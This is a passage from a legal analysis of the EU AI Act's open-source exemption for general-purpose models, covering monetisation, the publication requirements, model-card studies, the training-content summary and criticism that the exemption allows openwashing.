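It is harder to say whether a model counts as monetised when its provider collects personal data to check who is downloading it. Paragraph 79 permits user verification for safety as well as security, and most such checks involve personal data. Paragraph 87 excuses the processing of that data only if it is for "the security of the model". A provider that asks for identification to block someone it suspects of planning an attack is protecting the public, not the model. Read literally, paragraph 87 would therefore penalise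 a check that paragraph 79 allows. The two paragraphs are consistent only if "security" in paragraph 87 includes the safety purposes in paragraph 79. The Commission would probably accept that reading, because otherwise providers could not use much of its permission for user verification without penalty.

The provider would still need to show that it uses the data for nothing else. Passing verified addresses to a sales team would clearly fail this test. Based on the wording, a provider would also fail if it required names and employers so that it could report user numbers to a funder, even if it is a non-profit. The provider of an open model may also find it hard to show a security purpose, because anyone who downloads the model can lawfully pass it on to people the provider has never checked.

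Read as broadly as possible, paragraph 87 would apply to almost every release, because a server normally processes a downloader's internet address, which can be personal data under EU law, and a repository may require an account. The Commission probably did not intend this, particularly as recital 103 states that release through an open repository is not in itself monetisation. Hugging Face, which runs such a repository, says the rule applies when access depends on the provider receiving or processing personal data. That reading would exclude data that only the repository holds, but the guidelines do not explicitly limit the rule to the provider. A provider can reduce the risk by not asking the repository for its users' details.

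### Does the condition penalise open-source businesses?

Before the guidelines came out, Osborne (2025) told open-source developers in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide for Linux Foundation Europe, that the exemptions should not apply if they monetised their models. On that reading of recital 103, a company that funded an open model by selling support would have had to write documentation, while one that released an identical model with investors' money would not.

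Microsoft objected to the April approach in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. It sent the paper to Germany's economy ministry on 23 June 2025, according to its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). Microsoft argued that monetisation should mean only revenue that the original provider earns outside the open-source licence, not activities the licence permits, such as paid hosting, fine-tuning or adaptation. Microsoft had a commercial interest in this, as its cloud catalogue includes open-weight models. The Commission reached much the same result on paid hosting by asking whether the service is optional. The remaining burden falls mainly on companies that use downloads to collect sales contacts, and perhaps on those that sell share-alike models under a second licence.

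The opposite criticism is that large companies can give away weights to attract customers for their paid services and still avoid the documentation duties. The guidelines allow this, because paragraph 88 sets no limit on a provider's size or revenue. A large cloud company can sell hosting and premium versions and keep the exemption, provided that the model does not have systemic risk. Bird & Bird is therefore wrong to say that the guidelines reserve the exemption for "genuinely non-commercial, community-driven open-source projects". In their letter about Llama, which the Open Source Initiative published, the MEPs did not object to companies selling services.

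Orrick, Bird & Bird, Slaughter and May and Hugging Face do not discuss two of the smaller changes in their accounts of the exemption: the microenterprise carve-out and the decision to stop excusing data collection for compatibility and interoperability.

The Commission's compromise on paid services is reasonable. Selling support does not make published weights less open, so it is a poor reason to withdraw an exemption based on transparency. Large companies can more easily afford to write the documentation, but systemic risk, not revenue, determines which open models need closer supervision under the Act. Customers who pay for hosting or support can also ask for documentation in their contracts, whereas a firm that only downloads the weights has no such leverage.

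## Checking what has been made public

Under the last condition, set out in Article 53(2), the provider must publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and usage. A free model under the MIT licence can still fail this condition if its repository doesn't contain enough for other people to work with the model.

The European Commission interprets the condition in paragraphs 90 to 92 of its guidelines. Under paragraph 91, the information must be clear and specific enough, and in a suitable format, for others to access, use, modify and distribute the model. Paragraph 92 sets a minimum for usage information: the types of input and output (such as text or images), the model's capabilities and its limitations. The provider should also describe the technical means of building the model into an AI system, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools.

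### A checklist for the repository and model card

The Commission does not specify what the information on a model's architecture must include. The practical test under paragraph 91 is whether a competent engineer could load and fine-tune the weights using what the provider has published. The examples below apply this test.

| Item | Should pass | Likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A complete set of files that common tools can load and fine-tune | Missing files, or an encrypted version that runs but cannot be altered |
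| Architecture | A configuration file with the number and size of the layers, and code or a named library that implements them | A parameter count and the word "transformer" |
| Inputs and outputs | Types and formats, such as text in and text out | Nothing beyond the model's name |
| Capabilities | The tasks and languages the model handles | A marketing slogan |
| Limitations | Known weaknesses and unsuitable uses | No mention |
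| Integration | Instructions, hardware needs, software and recommended settings | Weights with no instructions |

Suppose the example company's repository includes all the required information except the model's limitations. It would fail the test, because limitations are part of the minimum in paragraph 92. The company would have to meet all five duties, even if it had already corrected its licence and stopped collecting email addresses.

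This is probably the company's easiest problem to fix. A one-sentence warning that the model can make mistakes might satisfy paragraph 92 on a generous reading, but it would not help a firm decide whether to use the model for, say, letters to patients in Polish. A safer entry would name the languages in which the model performs poorly, the date its training data ends and the kinds of question it tends to answer with made-up facts. The company would have to test the model to write this, even though an exempt provider doesn't have to document its evaluation results.

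A provider could object that the Commission has reintroduced part of a duty that Article 53(2) lifts. The Commission's wording on technical means nearly matches that of Annex XII, which lists what non-exempt providers must give to firms building on their models. The objection seems weak, since the article requires "information on model usage" and instructions for running a model are an obvious example. It is slightly stronger for information on a model's limitations, because an engineer can run the model without knowing them.

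### Do current model cards pass?

Nearly all popular models have a model card, but some cards lack safety-specific fields. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 models that were most downloaded as of 11 January 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models. They found that 498 had a card and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields.

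The second figure is only a rough guide to paragraph 92, because the analysis relied on searches for risk-related keywords. The keywords for chemical, biological and nuclear risks include "capabilit*", so a card that merely advertises a model's reasoning capabilities could count as discussing those risks. The search might also miss a card warning that a model performs poorly in Finnish. More usefully, the analysis found that safety sections often contain general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining what the developer tested or how the model fails. These warnings mention a limitation, but may not be specific enough for paragraph 91.

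Cards are less common across the platform as a whole. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, found a card file in 66.4% of about three million public model repositories, but did not check whether the file had meaningful content. A general-purpose model with no card would probably fail the checklist, unless its provider had published the information elsewhere. But many of these repositories probably hold small models or minor modifications that the duties don't cover.

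The main aim of their study was to find out how often people on Hugging Face refer to the AI Act. They collected public repositories for models, datasets and applications created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission's enforcement powers began. These contained more than 4.2 million cards, one million discussions and 73 million commits (recorded changes to a repository), which they searched for the Act's name, abbreviation and number. Two coders independently classified the 3,332 matches and agreed on 96% of them. More than half were false matches or not in English. Many came from the abbreviation "AIA", which is also the code for the Arosi language.

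Relevant mentions appeared in 1,394 cards (0.033% of the total), 41 discussions and 132 commits. In about four-fifths of those cards, the owners claimed compliance or assigned responsibility for it, often in a sentence or two. In nine, they claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One of these owners treated 10^23 FLOP as a threshold in the Act itself, although it is only the Commission's indicator. Users alleged violations in 15 discussions, ten of which were started by a single user.

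These counts do not measure compliance, because the search would miss a training summary or complete model card that doesn't name the Act. The study also excluded restricted-access repositories and mentions in languages other than English.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that publishers may say little about compliance because they are relying on the open-source exemption. This is a conjecture, since the researchers did not ask publishers or count claims to the exemption. They add that such reliance may often be misguided, partly because an older study found that fewer than half of models had a card. The share in their own data was higher. They also describe the exemption as requiring information about a model's training. The Act requires information about its usage instead, and an exempt provider can keep most details of training private.

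### What an exempt provider can leave undisclosed

Annex XI lists the contents of the documentation for the authorities, as Annex XII does for firms building on the model.

| Information | Non-exempt provider | Exempt provider |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, inputs and outputs, means of integration | Authorities on request; firms building on the model | Public |
| Capabilities and limitations | Firms building on the model | Public |
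| Type and origin of training data, and how the provider curated it | Authorities on request; firms building on the model | Partly public, through the training summary |
| Training methods and main design choices | Authorities on request | No routine disclosure |
| Compute and training time | Authorities on request | No routine disclosure |
| Energy consumption | Authorities on request | No routine disclosure |
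| Evaluation results | Authorities on request | No routine disclosure |

Article 53 requires every non-exempt provider to document evaluation results, but Annex XI gives detailed instructions for this only for models with systemic risk. The level of detail Annex XI requires depends on a model's size and risk. Providers that do not know a model's energy consumption may base the figure on the computing resources used.

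Once the exemption applies, nobody outside the company has a routine right to the information in the last four rows. Few companies volunteer it. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores major developers on what they disclose, only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute and energy used in their final training runs.

Article 91 still lets the Commission request any additional information it needs to assess a provider's compliance, with no exception for open-source models. For instance, the Commission could ask the example company for its compute estimate to check that the model is below the systemic-risk threshold. A request for energy figures would be harder to justify, because an exempt provider has no duty that depends on them.

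Providers also give up some confidentiality to qualify for the exemption. They have to publish their models' architecture and usage information, which competitors can then read, whereas non-exempt providers can limit their documentation to the authorities and firms building on their models, with protection for trade secrets.

### How far the training summary fills the gap

The public summary of training content, which exempt providers still owe, covers some of the missing information about data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that every provider must use. It covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning, and the level of detail depends on the source:

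- **Public datasets:** the provider names and links to each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and describes the rest in general terms.
- **Private datasets:** for data licensed from rightsholders, the provider states only that it has such licences and which types of content they cover. It names other private datasets only if their use is publicly known.
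- **Scraped websites:** the provider describes its crawlers, the period of collection and the kinds of site, and lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
- **User data and synthetic data:** the provider states whether it used them, describes the services that supplied user data, and names any general-purpose models on the market that generated synthetic data.

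The provider also describes how it respected reservations against text and data mining and what it did to remove illegal content. It must publish the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model, no later than the model's release.

A small company's domain list can be very short compared with its data. If the example company had scraped two million domains, it would list 1,000 of them, while a large company would list 200,000. The list would still show the sites that supplied the most text, but an author with a small website would probably not find their site there. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain. A provider that used a public web archive such as Common Crawl instead of its own crawler would name the archive and list no domains.

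The form shows only roughly how much training data a provider used. For text, a provider chooses between less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The example company would tick the last box for its 15 trillion tokens. That box is too broad to show whether a larger model has lost the exemption. A dense 100-billion-parameter model trained once on just over 10 trillion tokens would use about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The provider would tick the same box if it trained the model on more than about 16.7 trillion tokens, which would exceed the 10^25 threshold.

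The summary therefore helps a rightsholder find out where much of the data came from, but not how much of each source the provider used. It contains nothing on energy, compute or evaluation results. A provider might also fail to publish it. That would breach a separate duty, but the provider would not lose the exemption, because Article 53(2) does not make the summary a condition.

Early compliance was poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that what it calls an exhaustive search found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026. It adds that many major providers had released updated models but none of them had published a summary. The count was made almost seven months before the Commission could impose fines, so the number may have risen since.

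### The openwashing charge

Critics object that a provider can qualify for the open-source exemption without releasing its training data or code. The MEPs who wrote about Llama raised this objection along with others about its licence, but it applies even to models under the most permissive licences. Someone with only the weights can fine-tune a model, but cannot retrain it without a dubious source or reliably check whether test questions were in the training data. In the critics' view, the exemption rewards companies for publishing a model while withholding what others would need to study or reproduce it.

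The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, sets a higher standard. It requires the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe where the data came from, how it was selected and processed, and where others can obtain whatever is available. The developer does not have to release the data itself, although some critics insist on that.

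The initiative and Annex XI require nearly the same information about data, including its origin, scope, selection and curation. A developer has to publish this information to meet the initiative's definition, but an exempt provider doesn't have to write it down for the authorities.

Researchers who rate models find large differences in openness that the exemption does not recognise. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, argued that openness has several elements and comes in degrees, so judging it by a single feature such as the licence is risky. Their European Open Source AI Index concluded in December 2025 that the Mistral 3 family, from the French company Mistral, met a need for strong European models but did not set a new standard for openness. In the same month Artificial Analysis (2025), which tests AI models, gave its highest openness score, 89,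 to OLMo, a model family that the American non-profit Ai2 releases with its training data and code. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67.

The most detailed recent figures come from *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), which checked official documentation for 41 model releases against 24 criteria on pretraining, the main stage of training. ChatGPT made a first pass, and both authors checked every result. The 27 releases classed as open-weight met 5.2 criteria on average, while the 14 classed as open-source or reproducible met 16.1. Part of that gap comes from the method, because access to code and data affected both the classification and the score. Of the open-weight releases, 23 adequately disclosed the size of their data, one met the criterion on naming public datasets, and none provided training code.

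Disclosure did not reliably improve with newer models either. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Ministral 3, part of the Mistral 3 family, met three criteria and OLMo 3 met 17. Both have Apache 2.0 licences. If both also meet the other conditions, Article 53(2) gives Ai2 no extra benefit for publishing more about OLMo 3.

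The main reply to critics who want the exemption to require the release of training data or code is that Article 53(2) lists only weights, architecture and usage information. Exempt providers must still meet the duties on copyright and the training summary. The Commission would have had little legal basis for adding training data or code to the list, so these critics need to persuade the EU's legislators.

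Abolishing the exemption would also improve public transparency less than the charge implies. Non-exempt providers do not have to publish their datasets, code or Annex XI documentation. The AI Office and firms building on the models would get more information, but independent researchers would not.

The critics are right that the exemption is a poor guide to how open a model is, and that it gives companies no reason to publish more than the minimum. Their case is strongest on compute and energy, which neither the weights nor the training summary reveals. Providers near the systemic-risk threshold have to estimate their compute anyway, and they would lose little except some confidentiality by publishing the figure.
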